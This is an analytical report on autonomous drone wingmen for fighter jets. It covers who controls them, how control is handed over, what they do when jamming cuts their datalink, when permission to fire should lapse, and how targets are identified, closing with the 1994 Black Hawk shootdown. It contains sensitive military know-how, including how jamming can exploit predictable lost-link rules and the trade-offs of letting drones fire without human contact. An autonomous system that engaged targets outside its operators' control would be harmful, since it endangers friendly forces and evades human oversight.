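Unlike the Munich trials, those flights put people in a moving aircraft, but the pilots were judging software that flew their own jet. A wingman miles away is harder to judge because the pilot can't feel it turn and sees it only as a symbol. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposed measuring how natural and comfortable a wingman's flying seems to military pilots in simulated combat. If an autonomous wingman flies as a human would, the pilot leading it may be able to tell from a glance at the symbol that nothing is wrong.

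Trust doesn't help when the pilot can't check on the wingmen at all. A pilot turning hard to escape a missile may have no attention to spare for half a minute, even if the average is one quarter. During that time, the wingmen can act only on their last orders.

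## Who should control the wingmen: the pilot, a back-seater or an airborne battle manager?

A pilot who is too busy to direct the wingmen could leave them to someone in the back seat of a two-seat fighter, at a console in a radar aircraft, or on the ground. The U.S. Air Force is starting with the pilot of a single-seat F-22, while Australia has tried a controller aboard an E-7A Wedgetail. Neither has published a comparison of the four positions, so the judgments in this table are based mostly on what the aircraft and their crews already do.

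| | Single-seat cockpit | Rear seat of an F-15EX or F/A-18F | Radar aircraft such as the E-7A | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare attention | Least, and almost none in a defensive turn | More, though this person may also run sensors and weapons | Potentially a full-time job | Potentially a full-time job |
| View of the fight | Good for nearby threats, narrow beyond them | The same, with more time to study it | Wide | Only what others send |
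| Distance to the wingman | Usually short | Usually short | Often long | Longest |
| Survivability | Fast and, in an F-22, stealthy, but close to the enemy | Fast but not stealthy | Large, slow and easy to detect, so it must stay back | Safe from fighters, but a fixed site is exposed to missiles |
| Trained people | F-22 pilots, but few aircraft | Back-seaters on some types | Specialists on a small number of aircraft | Existing drone crews |

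Distance matters because the earth's curvature limits the range of a direct radio link. The maximum range in nautical miles is about 1.23 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in feet. An E-7A at 35,000 feet could reach a wingman at 30,000 feet from about 440 miles away. A ground station with a 50-foot mast could reach the same wingman from only about 220 miles, or 95 if the wingman dropped to 5,000 feet. Beyond that range, the station needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay its orders. Long links are also easier to jam because the signal arrives weaker. With the same equipment, a signal is a hundredth as strong after 200 miles as after 20.

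### The case for the pilot

In October 2025 the Air Force wrote in an assessment of its fighter fleet that the "F-22 remains the threshold platform for CCA", according to Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force achieves breakthrough in pilot drone teaming with F-22 test*. This means the program has to work with the F-22 first. The Air Force called the other fighters, including the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX, "an emerging consideration".

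Lockheed Martin presented the first F-22 test as a breakthrough for single-seat aircraft in particular. The company has a commercial reason to take that view, since every F-35 it sells has one seat and a customer who decided that directing drones takes two people would have to buy a different aircraft.

Heather Penney, who wrote *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) for the Mitchell Institute, a research organization that promotes air power, makes a better argument for the pilot. She opposes having a second operator direct or share control of a fighter's wingman, because the two could confuse each other and give contradictory instructions. "It's really important that you don't split leadership of that formation," she told reporters, according to C4ISRNET. Her argument can hold even if the pilot has little spare attention, as long as a late order from the pilot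 does less harm than two prompt orders that conflict.

That is often true close to the enemy. If the F-22 pilot turns south to escape a missile, the pilot knows about the turn before anyone else does. A controller elsewhere might send the wingman south as well, and the two aircraft could then get in each other's way or leave the north unwatched.

The Air Force has fewer than 190 F-22s. If each directed two wingmen, they could control fewer than 380 CCAs, even with every F-22 in the air. Meink's target is 500 CCAs by 2032, so the Air Force will need other controllers by then if it wants to use them all at once.

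### A second person in the same jet

In a two-seat fighter, the back-seater could control the wingmen. This is traditionally a weapon systems officer, who runs the sensors and weapons. The F-15EX Eagle II, a new version of the American F-15, has a rear cockpit with a large screen that the occupant can rearrange, and its crews have been thinking about who should use it.

*F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield* (Newdick, 2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which Maj. Aaron Eshkenazi, an F-15EX test pilot, described "a lot of discussion" about the back seat and listed a weapon systems officer, a cyber specialist and an air battle manager as possible occupants. An air battle manager directs fighters and assigns targets, often from a radar aircraft. In the same interview, Maj. Joshua Judy, a weapon systems officer, said the back-seat role might include command and control,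 and added, "we're talking about flying unmanned fighters out there". He found the new screen much easier to work with than the four older ones in the F-15E. Both men were describing possibilities, since the F-15EX had not yet begun testing with CCAs.

Penney's objection has less force here because the two crew members share an intercom and a map, and both feel every turn. A pilot can say "bring him south with us" in two seconds and leave the screen to the back-seater. The crew can still make mistakes, such as when the back-seater moves a wingman and forgets to tell the pilot. But two-seat crews already divide the work of flying and fighting, and they could include the wingmen in that division.

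However, a weapon systems officer in the back seat is busiest with ordinary work in the same minutes as the pilot, and a five-g turn makes a touchscreen as hard to use there as in the front. An air battle manager in that seat might have more time for the wingmen, but the pilot would then have to take on some of the sensor and weapons work.

The rear seat may also be empty. The Air Force at first planned to fly the F-15EX with one pilot, according to 45eNord.ca's *Les capacités air-sol s'insinuent déjà dans l'ensemble des missions du F-15EX* (2026). In mid-2026, the only operational unit flying it was an Oregon Air National Guard wing that had previously flown the single-seat F-15C. To use the rear seat for drone control, the Air Force would need to train more back-seaters or move them from other units. Australia would have an easier start because its two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornets already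 fly with a second crew member.

Boeing promoted its two-seat F-15EX as the command hub for a group of its Ghost Bat drones at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, according to Army Recognition's *Boeing's F-15EX Multirole Fighter Jet To Lead MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drones*. The two aircraft flew together seven months later.

### Valiant Shield 2026

The flight took place over the Philippine Sea during Valiant Shield, a large American-led exercise in the Pacific. Photographs that U.S. Pacific Air Forces released on July 2, 2026, show a Ghost Bat beside an F-15EX from the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX* calls it manned-unmanned teaming, a term that can cover anything from flying together to full control.

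Public accounts do not establish who controlled the Ghost Bat. EIN Presswire's *F-15EX returns to Pacific*, which carries the Air Force's article, reports that F-15EX aircrew "flew with" the drone and that human operators oversee such aircraft, but it does not name the operator. Newdick could not find out whether the two aircraft were connected, and says they may only have flown in formation for a photograph.

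The Ghost Bat's controller could also have been aboard another aircraft or on the ground. In *Boeing MQ-28 Participates in VALIANT SHIELD 2026* (2026), the manufacturer lists a dozen or so types and services that took part alongside the drone, including the E-3 and E-2D, both radar aircraft with controllers aboard. The Experimental Operations Unit, Jensen's command, led the CCA experiments from the island of Rota, according to Tran in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*. The exercise therefore adds nothing yet to the case for giving control to a back-seater. In 2025, the crews of a single-seat F-16C and a two-seat F-15E directed XQ-58A Valkyrie drones, which could provide a more useful comparison if the Air Force released measurements of how busy each crew was.

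### The controller in the radar aircraft

The evidence for the E-7A is more definite. On June 16, 2025, Boeing (2025) announced that a single operator aboard an airborne E-7A had controlled two Ghost Bats in flight and a simulated third. The trial took place over the Woomera range in South Australia. The drones acted as escorts, flying ahead of the E-7A to protect it, and carried out a mission against an airborne target that The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (2025) describes as simulated. Boeing's Australian subsidiary, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and AFRL developed the software together, according to MilitaryLeak's *Royal Australian Air Force Demonstrate MQ-28 Ghost Bat Teaming with E-7A Wedgetail* (2025).

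One person directed three wingmen at once, while the announced F-22 tests each used one. But the third wingman was simulated, so it could not run low on fuel or collide with anything. Boeing published no figures for the operator's workload, and the announcement did not identify the operator's position in the crew. If the operator had no other duties that day, the trial shows only that a person can direct three wingmen as a full-time job, not that an E-7A crew could add the job to its normal work of tracking aircraft and guiding fighters.

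American leaders have considered the same arrangement. Gen. CQ Brown, then the Air Force chief of staff, said that an E-7 or even a KC-46 refueling tanker might partially guide CCAs, Air Force Times reported. Penney told reporters that an air battle manager in an E-7 could also direct CCAs not attached to a particular fighter, such as a network of jamming aircraft. This fits her objection to split leadership, since the battle manager would be the drones' only leader.

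Air battle managers expect their work to grow. "As threats evolve, our capabilities modernize, and our roles and responsibilities expand," Namazi said in Air University's *Air battle managers DAF BATTLE NETWORK a lethal combo*. Namazi was speaking about battle management in general and did not claim control of the wingmen. More work would leave battle managers less time for the wingmen, unless software takes over some of the planning. In Air Force experiments in 2025, AI cut the time battle managers needed to draw up options from minutes or tens of minutes to tens of seconds, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management*. That is fast enough to decide which group of wingmen should meet which group of opponents, but too slow to tell one wingman how to avoid a missile.

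The E-7A is also a tempting target, because it is a converted Boeing 737 airliner that can't outrun a fighter and its radar transmissions reveal its position. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024), a Mitchell Institute study that drew on a wargame, lists an adversary's battle managers among the threats that American aircraft must defeat to win control of the air. An opponent would probably target American battle managers too. Shooting down an E-7A could leave all the wingmen without a controller, whereas shooting down an F-22 would affect perhaps two. The United States may also have few E-7s. Aviacionline's *Boeing and Royal Australian Air Force Successfully Test E-7A Wedgetail* noted in mid-2025 that the American purchase was in doubt, and Australia has only six.

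### Choosing by mission

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that who controls the wingmen should depend on the mission. Its paper *Cockpit or Command Center?* describes a hypothetical mission in which two F-35s, each with four CCAs, hunt enemy fighters. The flight leader finds more opponents than she expected, so she sends the drones to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back. She learns of the problem first and has to react at once, which is a good reason for her to command the wingmen.

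In another of the institute's examples, enemy fighters head for a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles from a squadron of F-35s. A commander with a view of the whole theater could send the F-35s' CCAs to protect it, leaving the F-35s to continue their mission at greater risk. An F-35 pilot might never hear of the danger and would have little reason to give up the wingmen. The institute therefore prefers a controller in a radar aircraft or a command center for defense against aircraft and missiles over a large area. For attacks close to friendly troops, it suggests a controller on the ground beside them, who can see what they need.

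These scenarios are invented, so they test the logic of each arrangement, not its performance. But they show a weakness in assigning wingmen permanently to anyone, because both situations could arise on the same afternoon. The F-35 leader in the first example should control her CCAs, and the commander in the second should be able to take them away.

Ground crews are likely to be involved whoever controls the wingmen in the air, because the wingmen need not share a runway with the fighters. Helfrich told the panel in the Air & Space Forces Association transcript that CCAs will not have to take off or land where crewed aircraft do. People on the ground could send a wingman toward a meeting point while the fighter that will lead it is still hundreds of miles away. The Air Force already has many people with related experience, including Jensen, who previously flew Reaper drones. It has named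 the new units autonomous fighter squadrons, but Jensen said it was still working out whether existing specialists could staff them or it needed a new kind of specialist.

A sensible division would have controllers on the ground or in a radar aircraft direct the wingmen in transit and during wide-area defense, and the pilot or back-seater direct them in a fast attack. For the attack, a two-seat fighter with a trained back-seater, if available, is probably better than a single-seater. However, each change of controller adds a moment when nobody may be sure who is controlling the wingman.

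### Handing over a wingman

Jensen expected such changes to be routine, telling the panel that no single operator will manage a CCA throughout its day and that there will be "potentially dozens of different people interacting with the system". Epperson also expected wingmen to pass back and forth between quarterbacks, and warned against treating a CCA as a "welded wingman" that stays with one fighter. Penney, who chaired the discussion, compared this with Reaper operations, in which one crew can pass an aircraft to another. Her earlier rule still works if a wingman changes leaders many times a day, as long as it has only one at a time.

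Everyone must know who holds the aircraft (who is responsible for its safety and must bring it home), who may task it, and who may authorize its weapons. One person can have all three powers, but the software should record them separately because one may sometimes pass to someone else without the others.

Suppose an E-7A operator has sent a wingman to the patrol north of the tanker and wants to hand control of it to an F-22 pilot. The sequence below is an illustration, not a published Air Force procedure.

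1. The operator offers the wingman and sends its position, fuel, weapons, current task and limits. The pilot needs the limits as much as the position, since a wingman with orders to keep its radar off will not search as the pilot may expect.
2. The pilot's interface sends the wingman a test message over the new link. If no reply arrives, the operator keeps the aircraft.
3. The pilot accepts. The wingman records the pilot as its new holder, refuses further tasks from the operator and reports the change to both.
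4. The pilot confirms the patrol or replaces it. Until then, the wingman continues with a task that its new leader did not choose.
5. Any earlier permission to fire expires. Someone with weapon authority must grant it again, with the present situation in view.

The third step prevents the two worst outcomes, where both people think they control the wingman or each thinks the other does. Both displays should use the wingman's own record to show who has control, because a spoken "you have it" is easy to miss on a crowded radio.

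If each handover took 15 seconds, handing over four wingmen one at a time would take a minute. Crews would do better to transfer the whole group in one exchange before the fight begins.

### Who settles a conflict?

After the handover, the E-7A operator may still see a threat that the pilot has missed. The safest rule is for the operator to ask the pilot to move the wingman rather than order the wingman directly. But the pilot may be too busy to answer when the request is most urgent. The designers could let the operator take the wingman back after a set delay, but they would have to make sure the pilot noticed. Having the wingman obey whichever order arrived last would be simpler but much worse, because an order held up by a slow link could override a newer one.

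Dividing the powers among different people avoids some conflicts but creates others. Edwards (2026) reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* that battle managers already prepare information for space and cyber operations they have no authority to execute. Authority over a wingman's weapons can also be divided. When a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone in December 2025, the authorization came from an E-7A while an F/A-18F tracked the target, according to Boeing's account in The Aviationist's *Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025).

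If the F-22 pilot tasks a wingman and an E-7A operator authorizes its weapons, their instructions can conflict. The operator might permit a shot at a contact to the north just as the pilot orders the wingman to withdraw south. The wingman can't do both, because it has to keep flying toward the contact to fire. One workable rule is that permission to fire never obliges the wingman to fire, so it withdraws. The choice is harder after a launch, because turning away too soon may leave the missile without course corrections. The crews need to agree before takeoff whether supporting the missile or withdrawing matters more.

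The split also lets a person with time to think examine the target while the pilot flies. But each may assume that the other has checked who is aboard it. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq while a radar aircraft was supervising the area, so a second observer is not enough by itself. The crews would have to agree in advance who must identify the target, and the operator should withhold authorization until that person reports having done so.

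## What does a wingman do when its datalink is lost or jammed?

In September 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said that an American CCA would by default fly back to base if it lost communications. He acknowledged to reporters that this "takes them out of the fight", according to Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024). An opponent who could jam every wingman's datalink could then send them all home without firing a missile. Kendall, who has since left office, did not explain how long a wingman would wait before turning back or whether it could still take a shot that a pilot had already authorized, both of which determine how much a jammer can achieve.

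### How a link fails

An opponent can break the link by transmitting noise on its frequencies. The noise does its damage at the receiver, where it competes with the signal from the other aircraft. If all the antennas are alike, the comparison is simple:

Noise / signal = (jammer power / radio power) × (distance between the two aircraft / distance from the receiver to the jammer)²

A wingman sent ahead of the fighter toward a jammer is closer to the jammer and farther from the pilot, so it can stop receiving orders while the pilot still receives its reports. As an invented example, suppose a jammer 80 nautical miles ahead of the fighter has 100 times the power of each aircraft's radio, and the link can cope with jamming up to 50 times as strong as the signal. If the wingman is 20 miles ahead of the fighter, the jamming it receives is about 11 times as strong as the signal, and the link works.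 At 40 miles ahead, the ratio is 100, and the wingman can no longer receive orders. But the ratio at the fighter is only 25, so the pilot still receives the wingman's reports and could easily assume that the link is working in both directions.

The aircraft can also block their own link when a wing or fuselage comes between the antennas. A five-g turn through 180 degrees at Mach 0.9 takes about 17 seconds, so a wingman programmed to return to base after ten seconds without a signal might leave just because its leader had turned to avoid a missile. Mountains can block the signal if either aircraft flies low. Two aircraft at 30,000 feet have line of sight out to about 425 nautical miles, so the earth's curvature is rarely a problem, but a weak signal may fade long before that.

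Sometimes the pilot stops transmitting on purpose to stay hidden. The wingman then needs a way to tell planned silence from a failure, such as a short message at agreed times. Frequent messages make the fighter easier to detect, but if they come only every two minutes, the wingman could fly 17 miles after a failure before detecting it.

A slow link can be more dangerous than a lost one, because if a pilot authorizes a shot and then cancels it, the cancellation might arrive several seconds after launch. An expiry time on every order would stop the wingman from acting on an old one, but it wouldn't help when a cancellation arrives too late.

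### What each type of link offers

The table compares three types of link that a CCA might use, based on their general properties rather than on tests with these aircraft.

| | Directional fighter link | Link 16 | Satellite relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Narrow beams between aircraft, as on the F-35 | A shared radio network that many Western military aircraft use | A satellite passes messages between users |
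| Range | Short, suited to a formation | About 300 nautical miles in normal use, with a clear path | Beyond the horizon |
| Detectability | Low outside the beam | Higher, because aircraft usually transmit in all directions | Low if the antenna sends a narrow beam upward |
| Resistance to jamming | High, unless the jammer is close to the line between the aircraft | Good against simple jammers, because the signal hops rapidly among 51 frequencies | Varies with the antenna and satellite; the long path weakens the signal |

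A directional link seems the best choice for a stealth fighter and a nearby wingman. However, each antenna has to keep pointing at an aircraft that may be turning hard. If the beams fall out of alignment, the aircraft have to search for each other again, perhaps with neither having the other's current position. Link 16 avoids that problem, but a wingman that switches to it near the enemy becomes easier to find.

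Kendall said that armed CCAs must be under "tight control", which for him included a direct, line-of-sight link. By that standard, a satellite link like the one in the F-35 test could be a backup, but not the only link to an armed wingman.

### From waiting to going home

A wingman that loses contact doesn't have to turn back at once. It could first try the responses that disrupt its mission least, then move on to others if those fail. The example below again uses the wingman guarding a gap north of a tanker for an F-22 pilot. The sequence and times are illustrative.

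| Response | What the wingman does | Tactical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Flies on for 20 seconds in case a turn has blocked the signal | It misses any urgent order |
| Try another link or relay | Switches radios, or sends messages through a second wingman | Transmitting may reveal both aircraft, and the second has to stay in a position to relay |
| Continue the last task | Patrols for five more minutes | The pilot can't move it if the threat comes from elsewhere |
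| Hold | Circles at an agreed point farther south | The gap is open, and the wingman burns fuel on a predictable path |
| Rejoin | Flies to an agreed meeting point with the F-22 | The gap is open, and friendly crews see an aircraft approaching that they can't contact |
| Go home | Follows an agreed route to base | The formation loses its sensors and missiles, probably for the rest of the mission |

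A wingman that heads home early lets an opponent gain a lot from a little jamming. At Mach 0.9 it covers about 8.6 nautical miles a minute. If it turns back after 30 seconds and the jamming stops after ten minutes, it will be 82 miles away and will need another nine and a half minutes to return. It will have been off station for 19 minutes and burned the fuel for more than 160 miles of flight. The opponent could jam it again as soon as it was back on station.

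The link may recover much sooner, because the wingman is flying away from the jammer and perhaps toward the pilot. But if the pilot sends it back to the same place, it will probably lose contact again. A display that marked where the link had failed would let the pilot move the patrol a little closer.

Continuing the last task makes jamming less effective. If the wingman will guard the gap for five minutes without contact, the opponent has to jam for longer than that to open it. A jammer is a powerful transmitter, so the longer it runs, the more time passive sensors have to locate it. However, the patrol may stop serving the pilot's purpose. For example, the tanker might move 30 miles west while the wingman keeps patrolling an area where there is nothing left to protect.

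Rejoining can be difficult because the wingman may know its leader's position only from the datalink, as in Have Raider. Without the link, the wingman has to find the leader with its own sensors or go to a place they agreed on earlier, but a leader in a fight may be far from that place. The wingman may also have trouble finding its way home if the opponent is jamming satellite navigation too. It can estimate its position by measuring its own movements, but the error grows with time.

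Little published flight evidence shows how well wingmen do any of this. Lockheed Martin did not describe what the aircraft did when testers cut the link during Have Raider, and General Atomics' list of tasks for the later F-22 and F-35 tests did not include continuing a mission after losing contact.

Every lost-link response depends on sound flight autonomy. The YFQ-42A crash in April 2026 is an example of that autonomy failing, although a lost link did not cause it. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company's president said the fault came from a new autopilot developed for the CCA prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. An aircraft's weight and center of gravity change as it burns fuel and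 releases missiles. A wingman that has fired one missile and lost its link needs an autopilot that allows for those changes, because nobody can send it a correction.

### Does permission to fire survive?

Suppose the pilot authorizes the wingman to fire one missile at a particular contact 30 miles to the north, and the link fails before launch. Letting the authorization lapse is safest for friendly aircraft, because the pilot might learn a moment later that the contact is friendly and have no way to stop the shot. But if every authorization lapses with the link, a jammer can prevent the wingman from firing at all.

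Under a less strict rule, the wingman's authorization to attack the named target stays valid. The pilot has already judged that aircraft, and a few seconds without the datalink may change very little. The main danger is that the wingman loses track of the target. If the target crosses paths with another aircraft while the wingman's sensors can't detect them, the software might apply the authorization to the wrong one. Designers could reduce this risk by making the authorization end when the track breaks, or after perhaps 30 seconds.

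The broadest rule lets the wingman keep attacking any aircraft that its software classifies as hostile within a set area and time. Under this rule, jamming the pilot's link does much less to stop attacks, but mistakes are more likely. An aircraft at Mach 0.9 covers 43 nautical miles in five minutes. A friendly jet that was well outside the area when the link failed could be in the middle of it before the authorization expired, and the pilot could not warn the wingman.

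If a wingman loses its datalink after launching a missile, turning for home may be more dangerous than staying, because the missile still needs course corrections. The wingman sends these over a separate link, so it can continue without any contact with the pilot if it is tracking the target itself. If the wingman leaves early, the missile may switch on its radar in the wrong place and find a different aircraft.

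A wingman that relies on another aircraft's sensors has fewer options. In the Ghost Bat's December 2025 shot, for example, an F/A-18F tracked the target. If the link carrying such a track fails, the wingman can't send its missile new corrections unless its own sensors can find the target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft not select and attack new targets when communications failed or deteriorated. Under this rule, a wingman could finish an attack on a target that an authorized person had already selected, but could not look for another.

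The sentence is missing from the current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, comments on the new one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He explains the wording now in that place, but not why the old sentence was removed.

The omission probably matters less than it first appears, because a semi-autonomous weapon by definition may still attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The 2023 directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of such a group and excludes general types of aircraft. A CCA that chose its own targets whenever it lost contact would have an autonomous mode, which normally needs approval from senior officials.

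The 2023 directive also requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator, and a wingman with no link can only stop. Under the directive, a wingman can therefore keep its permission to fire at a named target after losing contact, but only within the intended time and area. Kendall went further, saying that CCAs would not carry out engagements "uncontrolled".

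These rules may change before the first CCAs enter service. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3. Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a hasty revision could weaken testing and human judgment. He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire.

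### Finishing the fight or breaking it off

One reason to let wingmen fight on without a datalink is that autonomy is meant for such situations. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* lists the potential to carry out missions without communication links among autonomy's distinctive qualities. A capable opponent will probably jam hardest when the shooting starts, which is also when the pilot most needs the wingman's missiles. If the pilot has stayed back and relied on the wingman to attack first, the fighter could face several opponents alone if the wingman suddenly leaves.

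Kendall objects that nobody controls an engagement once the link is gone. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, argues that control includes a mental judgment and a physical act. On that view, a pilot's earlier judgment isn't enough if the pilot can no longer intervene. The objection is strong against an area authorization, because the pilot may never have considered the aircraft that the wingman attacks. It is weaker for a named target in the first few seconds, since pilots already fire missiles that they can't recall.

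An opponent could exploit either policy if the wingman followed it predictably. If wingmen always go home, jamming the link takes them out of the fight. If they keep attacking within an area, an opponent could jam the link just as friendly aircraft retreat through that area and cause the kind of incident Gallego fears.

The best compromise is probably to have one rule for continuing a task and a stricter one for firing weapons. A wingman could continue to patrol and search after losing contact, since a mistake there is usually less serious than firing at the wrong target. It could finish an attack on a named target if the track remained unbroken and little time had passed, but any broader authorization to fire would lapse at once. Some enemy aircraft would escape, but a brief burst of jamming would no longer force all the wingmen to leave the area.

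The Air Force could relax those limits later if the aircraft proved trustworthy. At a July 2026 discussion of trust in autonomous aircraft, Kendall said that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Defense News, 2026), and he recommended simulations and field experience. The most useful lost-link trials would cut the connection at the worst moments, such as just after the pilot has authorized a shot or while a friendly aircraft is approaching the target.

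## How does a pilot know that a wingman's target is an enemy?

Limiting a wingman to one named target protects friendly aircraft only if the pilot identified that target correctly. Beyond visual range, the pilot can't see markings or wing shape and has to rely on indirect evidence. An encrypted transponder reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no single signal identifies a hostile one nearly as reliably. When a wingman finds the target, the pilot has to judge the evidence secondhand.

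### Evidence from beyond visual range

American doctrine distinguishes positive identification, which relies on measurements or observations of an aircraft, from procedural identification, which relies on whether the aircraft follows airspace rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) lists methods of both kinds. The 2023 edition changed one word in the definition of combat identification, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

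Pilots usually start with transponder interrogation, the coded challenge described earlier. In the encrypted modes, Mode 4 and its successor Mode 5, both aircraft need matching secret codes, so an enemy can't easily fake a reply. But a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because someone loaded the wrong code, the equipment broke or a wing blocked the antenna. In 2001 a Pentagon requirements council told the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures, which led to a manual for all four services, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002).

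A radar can sometimes recognize the type of aircraft. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine alter the radar signal they reflect, and software compares the pattern with a library of known engines. This needs no cooperation from the target, but it works best when the radar can point into the engine, so a turn may hide the pattern. Knowing the type also doesn't establish which side the aircraft is on. The United States and Kuwait both fly the F/A-18, for example, and Iran flies the American-built F-5.

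Passive receivers can pick up the target's radar signals and match them to a known radar model. An opponent can defeat this by leaving the radar off and taking directions from another aircraft.

A contact's origin and behavior also help identify it. If sensors have followed it continuously since it left an enemy airfield, the pilot has good reason to think it is hostile, although a gap in the track weakens the case. Friendly aircraft are supposed to use agreed routes, heights and times, so crews may treat an aircraft that breaks these rules as hostile if nothing else identifies it. But a damaged friendly jet taking the shortest way home could break all of them. Crews may also apply one aircraft's identity to others flying close to it. The Joint Chiefs call this "guilt by association" and warn that it can get friendly aircraft shot at and protect enemy ones.

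Finally, a controller can match the contact to a position that a friendly crew has reported over a secure radio. This helps a lot when the controller has information the pilot lacks, but much less when both are looking at the same track.

### Hostile does not mean cleared to fire

The rules of engagement determine how much of this evidence a pilot needs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define combat identification as characterizing an object well enough "to support an engagement decision", so the standard can change with the situation. On a quiet patrol, the rules might require a failed interrogation, an aircraft type that only the enemy flies and confirmation from a controller. During a large attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, a commander might accept just a failed interrogation and a suspicious flight path, which would let fewer attackers through but increase the risk to friendly aircraft.

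A correct identification doesn't by itself permit a shot. The Joint Chiefs separate the authorities to identify a contact, to commit aircraft against it and to engage it. A pilot could therefore send a wingman toward a hostile aircraft and still need someone else's permission to fire. The rules might also forbid firing across a border, or at any target beyond visual range.

Commanders also set a weapons control status, which matters a great deal for a wingman working within broad limits. Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons free" would therefore expose every friendly aircraft with a broken transponder to attack, unless another method identified it first.

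### One silent aircraft in six

Suppose, for example, that an area contains 80 friendly and 20 enemy aircraft. If 5 percent of the friendly aircraft fail to answer an interrogation and no enemy answers, the silent group contains 4 friends and 20 enemies, so one silent aircraft in six is a friend.

If a second test, such as radar recognition of aircraft type, wrongly flags 5 percent of friends and correctly flags 95 percent of enemies, it will flag an average of 0.2 of the 4 silent friends and 19 of the 20 enemies. Friends then make up 0.2 / 19.2, or about 1 percent, of the aircraft that fail both tests, but the second test misses one enemy in 20.

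The same calculation in odds shows what each test contributes:

Odds of friend to enemy = (80 / 20) × (0.05 / 1) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.0105

The first term represents the mix of aircraft, the second the interrogation, and the third the second test. The third term is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that the second test wrongly flags 5 percent of the friends that failed to answer, not just 5 percent of friends in general. This assumption can easily fail. An electrical fault could disable a friendly jet's transponder and also cut off its position reports, so a controller waiting for a report would find the jet suspicious too.

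The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Friendly share of silent aircraft | Friendly share after second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% |
| 95 friends and 5 enemies | 49% | 5% |
| 20 percent of friends fail to answer | 44% | 4% |
| Second test wrongly flags half of the silent friends | 17% | 10% |

The second row shows that the same tests, on the same equipment, identify enemies less reliably when few of them are still flying, as at the end of a successful campaign. Airliners would make the results in every row worse, because they don't answer military codes either.

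### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A radar aircraft was supervising the area at the time. The fullest public account is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's inquiry by GAO, the investigative agency of Congress.

The F-15 pilots were searching a no-fly zone that other aircraft were not supposed to enter until fighters had checked it, but the Black Hawks were already inside. The day's flight schedule listed the helicopters' times only as "as required", so the pilots had no reason to expect friendly helicopters. In terms of the worked example, they assumed the wrong mix of friendly and enemy aircraft at the start, and would have treated silence as much stronger evidence of an enemy than it was.

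Their interrogations then failed. The head of the inquiry blamed the helicopters' code for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode, because the code was meant for use outside the zone. GAO disagreed, citing a later Air Force analysis that found the F-15s should still have displayed a reply with the settings the pilots described. Nobody established why Mode 4 failed. The lead pilot said on the day of the shootdown that he had received a friendly Mode 4 reply at first, and later testified that it had lasted only a second. He attributed the reply to a system fault.

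The crew of the radar aircraft had better information. They knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, and their equipment began receiving friendly replies about seven minutes before the shootdown. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the crew, but nobody mentioned the helicopters. An officer aboard the radar aircraft knew about the intercept and had the authority to stop it, but he later testified that he had not thought the pilots were committed to an attack.

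Each pilot made one visual pass. The leader looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and took them for Iraqi Hinds, partly because they were in the middle of Iraq. The wingman looked more briefly and from farther away. When the leader asked him to confirm that they were Hinds, he answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The Air Force inquiry concluded that the leader had reasonably taken this as confirmation. The officer who investigated the charges against the wingman thought it more likely that the leader had announced the attack before hearing the answer.

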